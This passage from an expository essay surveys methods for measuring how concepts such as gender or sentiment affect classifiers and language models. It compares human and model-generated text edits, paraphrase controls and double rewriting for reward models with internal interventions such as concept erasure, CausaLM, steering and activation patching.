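The scores alone don't explain why "not bad" is different. The classifier may have correctly learned that people who write "not bad" are less enthusiastic than people who write "great", or it may handle negation poorly. It must combine "not" with the following word to some extent, since "not bad" scores higher than "not good", but it may do so imperfectly. The tester could try "decent", which expresses similar sentiment without a negation. A score near 0.40 would suggest that the classifier responds to faint praise, whereas a score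 of 0.85 would suggest that the negation is the problem and that "faint praise" is the wrong name for the new category.

### Groupings that fit the model but not the concept

Instead of starting with a human concept and checking whether it is consistent, we could let the model's behavior determine the categories. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed a way to do this for images. They group two images together if showing either one would make some behavior equally likely:

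P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

T is the behavior, i and j are images, and "man" means replacing the image without changing anything else in the world. They call the variable that records an image's group the visual cause of the behavior. They stress that pixels constitute an image's features and do not cause them, so intervening on the visual cause always means changing the pixels.

In the paper's main example, black-and-white images can contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes the behavior more likely. A vertical bar has no effect, but it appears whenever a certain hidden cause is present, and that cause also makes the behavior more likely. The two kinds of bar therefore predict the behavior equally well. The method groups images by whether they contain a horizontal bar, because only drawing in a horizontal bar changes the behavior.

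Chalupka and colleagues then trained a neural network to edit images so that they moved to the other group while changing as little as possible. An edit must also leave the vertical bars unchanged to count as an intervention on the visual cause alone. At first, about 40% of the edits failed to change the behavior as intended, but this fell to about 6% after twenty rounds of testing edits and retraining on the results. Chalupka and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be impossible to change the cause without also changing a feature that merely correlates with it.

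The bars are easy to describe because Chalupka and colleagues designed them that way. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) points out that the same approach can find causal variables that have no simple description. Huang and colleagues applied it to data from a job training program, using age, education and whether participants had received the training to group them by how their earnings changed. When they asked for two groups, one consisted mostly of younger people who had received the training and the other mostly of older people who had not. These groups may help predict earnings, but they combine a treatment with a personal characteristic and don't match any category people ordinarily use.

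For a classifier with fixed parameters, the method simply groups texts that receive the same score. These groups are causally consistent by definition, but they explain nothing. Saying that a review scored 0.95 because it belongs to the group of reviews that score 0.95 only repeats the output. In the lobster example, all four phrases have different scores, so each would form its own group. Huang and colleagues warn that, in general, no two detailed states belong together if each has its own effect. They prove that approximate groupings always exist, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone could name or understand the groups.

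Someone who wants to understand the classifier can use these groups to improve her concepts. If she allows scores within a group to differ by 0.05, "terrible" and "not good" belong together but "great" and "not bad" remain separate, so she can see where the distinction between positive and negative fails. She can then look for a description of the new groups and test it on more phrases.

An auditor has less freedom to change the concept. Suppose she finds that a hiring model responds strongly to membership in a women's society and hardly at all to names and pronouns. "Mentions a women's society" has a more consistent effect on the model's scores than "gender". But the people who asked for the audit want to know how the model treats women, including women who don't belong to such a society. She should keep gender as the concept and report its effect separately for each cue.

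Choosing the groups after seeing the scores can also make an effect look more precise than it is. A tester who drops "not bad" because its score doesn't fit, then reports that positive sentiment has an effect of about 0.9, has measured only the effect of plain praise. She can avoid this by asking readers to classify the phrases before she runs the classifier. Using the readers' categories also lets her compare models, since groups chosen to suit one model may not suit another. A second classifier might score "not bad" like "great" but score "terrible" and "not good" far apart.

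## What experiments with edited texts show

A tester who edits a text needs some reason to believe that only the concept changed. She can ask readers to confirm this, or generate both versions of the text from a causal model that changes only what she specified. She can also apply a fixed rule, such as replacing every "he" with "she", and assume that nothing else changed because no other word did. Researchers have tried all three methods, and their results suggest how much of the measured effects is due to the concept.

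### Reviews that people rewrote

Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable and had crowdworkers edit them, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five workers then labeled each aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from 1 to 5 stars. An aspect label counted if at least three of the five workers agreed on it. By this standard, 99% of the edits achieved their goal.

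The labels cover food, service, ambiance and noise, so they can't reveal a change in anything else. For example, the collection includes two edits of the same review, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The first was meant to make the ambiance negative, and the second to leave no opinion about it. For each text, three of the five ambiance labels matched the goal, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. The rating rose from 1 star to 5, but surely because the diner's opinion of the whole afternoon had changed.

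That pair is an extreme case, but many edits were extensive. The distances between originals and edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, on a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (completely different texts).

The collection is still useful for estimating how much each aspect matters. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, first in the workers' ratings and then in the predictions of BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers trained on the original task.

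| Aspect | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. The order is the same in both, though BERT seems to give service and ambiance more weight than people do.

The human averages also do not add up. Changing food sentiment from negative to unknown adds 1.37 stars and changing it from unknown to positive adds 1.02, for a total of 2.39, but changing it directly from negative to positive adds only 1.84. If all three figures came from the same texts, the two steps would sum to the direct change. The figures come from partly different sets of reviews, which may explain the gap, since such averages depend on which reviews and edits are in the sample.

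The collection contains two different edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and a goal, so we can check whether the choice of wording matters. Most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the choice of edit adds some noise but has no major impact. However, one star is about as large as the average effect of service. The comparison also uses only human ratings, and a model's output might change more with wording than those ratings do.

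The collection's main purpose was to test explanation methods. Each method predicted how a model's output would change if one aspect of a review changed, and the researchers compared that prediction with the actual difference in output between the two versions. They tested six existing methods and a simple baseline, which finds another customer's review with the labels that the edited review should have and uses the model's output for that review in place of its output for the edited one.

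For BERT, the baseline predicted the size of the change best, with an average error of 0.44, compared with 0.54 for the next best method and 0.67 for random guesses. Only two of the six methods equaled or beat the baseline on any measure. TCAV, which Goyal and colleagues had also compared with their causal measure, predicted the direction of the change no better than random guessing. These are poor results for the explanation methods, since the baseline relies on a different diner's review of a different meal.

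### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker and colleagues object that even careful human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. Their job applications instead come from a causal model that they can rerun with one value changed. They built two more collections in the same way. One contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse has experienced violence at work, and the other contains medical forum posts, from which a model predicts a disease. The three collections contain 998, 1,317 and 932 pairs of texts, each about 300 to 350 words long.

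The equations decide what changes along with the concept. In the job applications, the applicant's level of education is

E = 0.4 × (R + A + G) + ε

rounded to the nearest whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). G is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, A is an age group from 0 to 2, and ε is random. R stands for race and is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian applicants. Take a White woman in the middle age group with ε = 0.2. Her value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. As a man, the same applicant would have 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, which rounds to a master's. With ε = 0.35, both values round to a master's and the degree stays the same.

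The effect of gender in these data therefore sometimes includes an extra degree, and the effect of race includes an assumption that education rises in equal steps from one group to the next. Toker and colleagues based the general pattern on US labor statistics. They reasonably argue that the benchmark's equations don't have to be realistic for comparing explanation methods, because a good method should recover whatever effect the changed texts have on the model.

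The causal model's equations set the concept values, but GPT-4o writes the text. In one pair of nurse interviews, the nurse changes from a man to a woman and also moves from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends partly on gender in the causal model. Both are licensed practical nurses, but the man says he first trained as a registered nurse and then found his calling as a practical nurse, while the woman says she chose the shorter training to enter the field quickly. No concept in the causal model covers this difference, and it could easily affect how a reader or a classifier judges the two nurses.

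GPT-4o can also leave out a concept it was meant to express. When 13 people checked a sample of the texts, they found 94.2% of the intended concept values overall but only 84.7% in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect the model filters socially sensitive content. If an application never reveals the applicant's race, an intervention on race can affect a classifier only through other concepts, such as education.

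They used the collections to test eight explanation methods on five models, three of which they had trained for the task. The best method for individual texts was again to find a similar existing text with the new concept value. Similarity was measured with a language model trained to predict the same label as the model under study. The method's average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it correctly ordered the effects of two concept changes 74% of the time. This success may come partly from a resemblance between the two models. The error was 0.16 when the model under study was a newer version of the one that measured similarity, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o.

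Asking a language model to edit the text did much worse, with an error of 0.55 and the right order only 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Earlier researchers had found that such edits gave the best explanations on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think the restaurant test favored these edits because people and language models both change as little as possible when they edit, so a method could do well by imitating human editors.

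The two tests also measure different effects. The workers who edited the restaurant texts tried to keep all other aspects fixed, whereas the causal model lets a change of gender alter education. An editor who turns a woman's application into a man's and leaves the degree alone has made the right edit for the first test but the wrong one for the second. Telling the editor which concepts might change as a result doesn't seem to help much. In a comparison on job applications, this instruction gave an error of 0.57, while an instruction to keep every other concept fixed gave 0.54. The editor may be unable to guess how much education should change, since that depends on equations it has never seen.

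The same pairs also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. GPT-4o reacted less to an applicant's race, gender and age than most of the other models did, and Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it to do so. But in the nurse interviews, it reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four.

### A gender swap and a paraphrase

A rule that swaps gendered words avoids most of these difficulties, because anyone can list the words it changes. But a changed answer may have little to do with gender, because some answers would probably have changed after any rewording.

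*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes every edit as a compound treatment that changes both the concept and the wording. The edit is definite, but it is unclear how much of its effect comes from each change. The paper cites VanderWeele and Hernán's work on versions of treatment and proposes a control like a placebo. Each text gets one edit that changes the concept and another that only paraphrases, to test whether the first changes the output more than the second.

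The concept edit and the paraphrase it is compared with have to change about the same share of tokens (words or parts of words). When Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical cases and asked a model whether the patient could manage at home, changing 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, and changing 60% altered 14%. They therefore had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that matched the concept edit's share of changed tokens, to within half a percentage point where possible. In one case, a 28-year-old woman describes a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat" to "fairly".

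They applied this control to several existing tests of bias:

| Test | What the edit changes | Result compared with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, smaller model | Patient's gender | 14.9% of answers change, against 14.1%; not significant |
| MedQA, larger model | Patient's gender | 7.4% of answers change, against 6.0%; significant |
| MedPerturb | Patient's gender or style of writing | 5 of 120 tests significant, none of them for gender |
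| DiscrimEval | Gender, race or age | 0 of 14 comparisons significant |
| Biographies | Subject's gender | Clear shift away from "professor" for women |

The researchers used 919 medical exam questions from MedQA in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. In the smaller model, changing the gender altered only 0.8 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, or about seven questions. Without the paraphrasing control, a tester would probably conclude that this model often lets gender influence its diagnoses. The larger model changed fewer answers in both conditions, but gender did have an effect beyond that of paraphrasing (p = 0.038). A small effect of gender can thus be easier to detect in a model that is less sensitive to wording.

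MedPerturb contains 100 medical cases with three questions about each, such as whether the patient needs to visit a clinic. Its creators had concluded that gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. In the new analysis, all five significant results came from making the patient's language more colorful, and all five were in the smaller of the two models. These results need some caution because colorful rewriting often changed more than half of the text, while the paraphrases used as a control sometimes changed much less, which made the control weaker than intended. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within the intended range.

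A more common precaution is to run the same prompt several times and check that an edit changes the answers more than random variation does. This test would have been much less strict in MedPerturb, where 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect beyond random variation, but only two of those 14 also showed a significant effect when compared with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues note that the two analyses use different statistics, which may account for part of the difference.

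Two checks suggest that the method works. The first was to swap the patient's gender and ask "Is this patient male?". The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. The second was to ask the same question after raising the patient's age by one year, which should make no difference. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and the fifth showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046). The method can therefore detect an obvious effect and rarely detects one that isn't there, but neither check shows that it would detect a small effect.

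### Changes in a consistent direction

Most of these tests compare the size of two changes and ignore their direction. Suppose swapping gender lowers a score by 0.5 in every text, while paraphrasing raises it by 0.5 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half. The average size of the change is 0.5 in both cases, so a test of size would find no difference, even though only the swap consistently puts one gender at a disadvantage.

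The biographies show how much this can matter. Yang and colleagues took equal numbers of professors and nurses, and of women and men, from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, and asked two versions of the language model Qwen3 to choose between the two occupations. They measured the answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". Then they estimated the coefficient β in

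Δ = β × d + noise

where Δ is the difference in log-odds between the swapped biography and its paraphrase, and d is 1 if the swap produced a woman and −1 if it produced a man. The estimates were −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one, with almost no chance that either was an accident of sampling.

A drop of 0.5 in the log-odds would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% if a model gave the two occupations equal probability, but the models rarely did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, and at a log-odds of 15 the probability stays above 99.9999% after such a drop. Swapping gender therefore changed the chosen occupation only slightly more often than paraphrasing did, by less than one percentage point. The bias is real and consistent, but it would affect the outcome only for the few biographies that are hard for the model to classify.

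The DiscrimEval result looks less reassuring in this light. Each DiscrimEval prompt describes a decision about a person and states the person's gender, race and age, and the analysis used 70 of these scenarios. In the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the shift in the biographies. Yang and colleagues report only tests of size here, because they thought their directional method suited these comparisons less well. These tests show that changing race did not reliably move the answers further than a paraphrase did, but not whether it moved them more consistently in one direction.

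Paraphrasing may also shift a model's answers consistently in one direction. In 50 cases about pain treatment, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, an old model that earlier researchers had found to treat racial groups differently. After correction for the number of tests, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. When they compared the cases with their paraphrases, 18 of 28 comparisons were significant. These tests concern the average probability of refusing treatment, so random changes in both directions can't explain the result. The paraphrases must have shifted that probability consistently one way.

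One reason could be that paraphrases alter the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably consider that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning, and that such changes make the effect of a concept edit harder to detect. Because their medical samples are also small, they interpret a negative result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of rewording, which is weaker than a finding that gender has no effect.

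If a patient's diagnosis would have been different had her record described a man, it may not matter much to her that a synonym might have changed it too. It matters more to the people who have to fix the model, because training it to ignore gender would do little about a general sensitivity to wording.

### Rewriting a text twice

Many concepts are too complex to change with a rule that swaps words, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o tends to correct spelling mistakes even when the instructions tell it to change nothing else. A comparison between the original and the rewrite then includes the effect of better spelling.

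They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original value of the concept. Let y be a text with the concept, y′ the rewrite without it, and y″ the rewrite of y′ that puts it back. If R is the score, the usual estimate of the effect is R(y) − R(y′), and theirs is

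R(y″) − R(y′)

Both texts in the second formula have been through GPT-4o, so both have corrected spelling.

To test this, they chose a concept that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added spelling mistakes only to reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, then rewrote it again so that it did. Both rewrites scored −5.6. The usual estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel. The new estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole sample, the usual estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while the new one stayed close to it.

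In comparisons of existing answers, several leading reward models seemed to strongly prefer long answers to short ones. The estimated effect of length was much smaller with the double-rewriting correction, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of the simpler comparison.

The method provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions, so GPT-4o must not correct more spelling when it makes a review positive than when it makes it negative. Second, the unintended changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the concept. This second assumption would fail if, for example, a reward model penalized spelling mistakes only in negative reviews.

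The first assumption is harder to accept for sentiment. One of their texts begins a list of what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. To make the answer negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again raised the score to 0.109. The double rewrite gives an effect of 0.070 and the single rewrite 0.068, so the correction makes almost no difference. But the negative version is also a strange and probably false answer to the question. The reward model may have penalized that, and a second rewrite can't correct for it because only the negative version has this fault.

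A concept may not be defined for some texts, which leaves a rewrite no value to change. For example, one chatbot answer asks whether the user wants to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two rewrites for sentiment, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases and say they use only datasets where the concept is consistently well defined. They accept that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgment, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

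### From the effect of an edit to the effect of a concept

The shift of about −0.5 in the biographies is the most convincing effect of gender in these experiments, because it is consistent and is larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Strictly speaking, it is the average effect of replacing all the gendered words in a biography. Yang and colleagues likewise say that their tests in general measure particular ways of expressing a concept, not the concept itself.

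Changing only the pronouns and changing only the first name could both shift the output more than a paraphrase does and still have very different effects. Comparing each edit with a paraphrase is therefore not enough to support a claim about gender in general. A tester would also need to compare several gender edits of the same biography with one another. The pairs of restaurant edits with the same goal are a small example of such a comparison, although the published results cover only human ratings.

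More comparisons would help less with a concept that people understand in different ways. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer produces different rewrites from asking for a more helpful answer with additional information, so changing the instructions changes the attribute under study. If the two instructions gave effects of 0.2 and 0.6, the reward model might be inconsistent, or the instructions might describe two different concepts. More rewrites would make both estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show which one should be called the effect of "helpfulness".

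How well these results apply to newer models is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues tested open models from 2025 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters. In their medical tests, the larger models were less sensitive to rewording, so the strongest models of late 2026 may change far fewer answers after a paraphrase. The study's most sensitive measures require the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, which companies often don't disclose. An outsider testing a commercial model may have to count changed answers instead, and in the biographies that method barely detected the effect.

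## Changing a concept inside the model instead of in the text

Editing a concept in a text usually changes something else too, so some researchers leave the text alone and change the model's internal representation of it. A neural network processes a text in layers, and each layer produces activations, which are vectors, or long lists of numbers. Researchers can overwrite these numbers mid-run, and the later layers continue from the new values. If part of a vector encodes that Nancy Lee is a woman, changing only that part might provide a single, exact manipulation of gender, which no edit of her biography does.

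### Removing a concept

Linear erasure makes a concept unreadable to simple classifiers. It starts from texts with labels, such as biographies marked "man" or "woman". As *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) explains, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) first trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors. Such a classifier multiplies each number in a vector h by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, INLP replaces h with

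h′ = h − (w · h) w / (w · w)

Now w · h′ is zero for every text, so this classifier can't distinguish men from women. Another classifier may still detect gender from other information in the vector, so INLP trains a new one and repeats the step until none succeeds. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) achieves the same goal with a single formula and changes the vectors as little as possible.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear ones can still recover the concept. The later layers of a neural network are also nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use the concept that INLP or LEACE was meant to remove.

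An early alternative was to retrain the model. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, gave the language model BERT extra training with two further tasks. One concerned the treated concept, which BERT was supposed to forget, and the other a control concept, which it was supposed to remember. In simplified form, the training minimized

L = L_language + L_control − λ L_treated

L_language is BERT's error in its ordinary training tasks, such as predicting missing words. The other two terms are the errors of classifiers trained to identify each concept from BERT's vectors. Because of the minus sign, BERT lowers its total loss by making the treated concept hard to identify, while the classifier for that concept is still trained to identify it. The number λ sets how much weight is given to removing the treated concept. The control concept protects against confounding. If gender and race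 are correlated in the texts, a model that loses information about gender might also lose information about race.

Feder and colleagues then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered version. They estimated the effect of the treated concept as the average difference between the two classifiers' outputs on the same texts.

### How close CausaLM came

To check these estimates, Feder and colleagues needed cases where they could compute the true effect. They used templates to generate 33,738 sentences about people's moods, and a classifier had to identify the mood in each one. Swapping the gender turned "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" into the same sentence about Dan, and swapping the race changed only the name. In a third experiment, where a classifier judged the sentiment of reviews, they deleted every adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's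 a table".

They varied how strongly the concept correlated with the correct answer in the data. The table compares the true effects with the estimates from CausaLM and, for gender and race, from INLP. The figures are based on absolute changes in the classifier's probabilities, so they measure the size of an effect but not its direction.

| Concept | Correlation with the answer | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
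|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strongest | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strongest | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |
| Adjectives | Weakest | 0.397 | 0.385 | Not tested |
| Adjectives | Strongest | 0.634 | 0.603 | Not tested |

CausaLM was never off by more than 0.04, and it was far more accurate than INLP, which has no control concept. But an error of that size matters when the true effect is small. For race with almost no correlation, the estimate was more than three times the true effect. (Abraham and colleagues later included both methods in their comparison on restaurant reviews.)

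CausaLM can also estimate the effect of a concept that no one can edit separately in the text. Feder and colleagues estimated the effect of a film-related topic on a sentiment classifier. When the topic had little correlation with sentiment, the estimate was 0.207 for film reviews and 0.140 for electronics reviews. A larger effect for film reviews makes sense, but they had no true values to compare the estimates with, because they couldn't remove the topic from a review without rewriting it completely.

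### Adding a direction or copying activations

Steering pushes the activations toward a concept. A common method, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes, is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other:

v = average of h for women − average of h for men

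During a later run, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.

In activation patching, the researcher instead copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, she runs the model on a man's biography and a woman's, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If she copies an entire layer, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the woman's biography, so the output is the same as if she had replaced the text. If she copies only part of a layer, she has to decide which part represents gender. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) write in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that methods for finding that part learn from pairs of inputs that are identical except for the property in question.

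### What makes a vector the "gender" vector

"Add 2v to the activations at layer 12" is about as well defined as a treatment can be. For a given model and text, it determines the output probabilities, as VanderWeele's definition requires. But the claim that v represents gender rests on the labels and examples researchers used to calculate v, not on the instruction itself.

An invented model shows how this can go wrong. The model represents each biography by two numbers: g, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and n, which is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor. Its score for "nurse" is 0.1 + 0.5n, so it ignores gender. In the sample, 60% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The average vector is therefore (1, 0.6) for women and (0, 0.2) for men, and the difference is

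v = (1, 0.4)

Adding v to the vector of a male professor, (0, 0), gives (1, 0.4) and raises the score for "nurse" from 0.1 to 0.3. The entire increase comes from the second number, although the model seems to respond to gender.

The women's biographies score 0.4 on average and the men's 0.2, so the increase of 0.2 equals the difference between the groups, which is Holland's prima facie effect and includes confounding. This happens whenever the score is a weighted sum of the activations and the researcher adds the difference between the two groups' average activations. Although she has intervened on the model, she gets the same number as she would by comparing the existing texts.

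She can avoid this by calculating v from pairs of biographies that differ only in gender. The occupations then cancel, v is (1, 0), and the score doesn't change. But someone first has to decide which words a change of gender should affect and edit the biographies. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar problem with photographs. If 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the vector for "cat" may be close to the vector for color.

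The example also shows that steering can create a state that no text would produce. In this model, n is 0 or 1 for every actual biography, so none produces the state (1, 0.4).

### Removing gender and changing it

Erasure compares a representation that reveals gender with one that doesn't, whereas an audit for bias usually compares a woman with a man. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they tested their method on adjectives, they deleted the adjectives from the text, which matched what the method did to the representation, but in their gender experiment they checked the estimated effect of removing gender against the effect of swapping it.

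Erasing a concept can have a different effect from swapping it, even if erasure works perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives a biography a score of 0.90 if the subject is a woman and 0.70 if the subject is a man, and half of the biographies are about women. Swapping the subject's gender changes each score by 0.20. If the classifier gives every biography 0.80 after gender is erased, each score changes by only 0.10. The average change would also be 0.10 if the common score were any other number between 0.70 and 0.90.

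We would therefore expect erasing gender from balanced data to have about half the effect of swapping it. But CausaLM's estimate for the balanced data was 0.125, larger than the swap's effect of 0.086, so it probably included something besides the effect of gender. One possible reason is that CausaLM compares two separately trained classifiers, which may disagree about a sentence for reasons unrelated to gender. Because the measure uses absolute changes, such disagreements add up instead of canceling.

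Canby and colleagues compared removal and swapping directly, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". The target concept was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the operation was supposed to leave the grammatical number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged. They checked each with a separate probe, a classifier that reads a property off the activations. Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction for the subject is to the intended one, and selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. Both range from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer.

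| Method | What it does to the target | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps it, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Swaps it, nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 |

If INLP had removed the target completely, the probe would have given "singular" and "plural" a probability of 50% each. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of them a probability of about 83% on average.

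AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that it works much better than INLP because the result of a swap corresponds to an actual sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy". No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no example of what the activations should look like after number is removed. The probes weren't trained on such activations either, which may have made their outputs unreliable.

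Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar difficulty in *Intervention Lens*, using De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. They changed the vector that represents a biography and had another model turn the new vector back into text. When they used LEACE to erase gender from women's biographies, readers took 66% of the resulting texts to be about men and 26% to be about women, and found only 8% unclear. The model that wrote the texts may have added a gender because English biographies rarely omit it, so the result doesn't prove that the vector still encoded gender. But it shows how hard it is to find a text that corresponds to "no gender".

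### What changes along with the concept

Avitan and colleagues also swapped gender by making the vectors of men's biographies resemble those of women's biographies in average and spread. Readers took 86% of the resulting texts to be about women. One original describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handles "a variety of different issues". After the swap, "Ms. Wax" practices employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. After a larger change in the same direction, she practices family law, including child custody.

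Such changes were common. After a swap from man to woman, words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more frequent, while "prof" and "hardware" became rarer. Turning a vector back into text introduces errors, so the researchers compared the results with texts reconstructed without changing gender. The swap therefore seems closer to a natural effect of gender, in which other features change as they usually do, than to an isolated one.

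Removing one concept from an image generator can similarly damage others. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) used a second model to check whether the generator's pictures still showed what the prompt described. After one method erased "cat", the success rate fell from 100% to 14% for cats and 29% for kittens. The drop for kittens is hard to call a side effect, because kittens are cats. But the rate for panthers also fell, from 84% to 42%, while the rate for hot air balloons stayed at 100%.

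In text generation, side effects are harder to measure because a language model picks each word partly at random, so two runs can differ without any intervention. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solved this by treating the choice as

next word = the word with the largest value of score + noise

and using the same noise before and after an intervention. Any difference then comes from the intervention. They gave models the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, which mostly had nothing to do with gender. Steering gender still changed the continuations. Even the most precise method they tried, which edits a single fact such as the location of the Louvre, produced a median difference of roughly 10–15% from the original text. These distances may exaggerate the direct effect, since one different word early in a sentence can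 change every word after it.

In the most extensive test, Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) studied 67 behaviors, such as being concise, thorough or open about uncertainty, in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behavior that they could change reliably (47 to 52 per model), and another model then scored all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of a steered behavior and another behavior showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions.

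Some of these side effects would occur however one changed the behavior, because a concise answer can't also be detailed. But that explains only part of the result, because steering also links behaviors that usually vary more independently. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and brief answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering, while the strongest pattern in unsteered answers accounted for only 8.6% to 10%.

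Steering a model with a vector can also produce an effect that isn't specific to the concept the vector is meant to represent. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. These vectors were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, but three vectors for other purposes had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A researcher who tested only the intended vector would have found an effect in both models and might have attributed both effects to the task.

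One remedy is to keep the altered activations within the range that real inputs produce. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) does this for erasure and tests it in 119 settings, including 13 language models. The restricted edits removed the concept with less damage to other information than comparable unrestricted edits. The restriction reduces the risk of creating states that no text would produce, but a realistic state can still be the wrong one. For example, "Ms. Wax" the family lawyer is a plausible person, but she differs from Barry Wax in more than gender.

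### Checking a vector against edited texts

A defender of these methods can accept this evidence and reply that it is a reason to test them rather than abandon them. The operations are exact and repeatable, and their side effects are partly predictable. Without running the steered model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken another behavior in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged as major side effects. Canby and colleagues add that earlier critics had studied only linear removal, and that in their own experiments the more reliable operations tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

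Researchers can also compare a vector directly with edited texts. Let h(x) be the activations for a man's biography x, let x′ be the same biography after an editor has changed the gender, and let F be the part of the model that turns activations into a score. If v does the same as the edit, then

F(h(x) + v) ≈ F(h(x′))

The test is most convincing on biographies not used to calculate v. Agreement would be good evidence that v reproduces this edit's effect on the score.

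But the test can't show which edit is the right one. Three ways of changing gender lowered the invented classifier A's "professor" score by amounts ranging from 0.02 to 0.12. A vector that reproduces the smallest drop won't reproduce the largest. The researcher can't tell from the activations which of the three edits changes only gender, so moving the intervention inside the model doesn't remove the ambiguity of editing the text.

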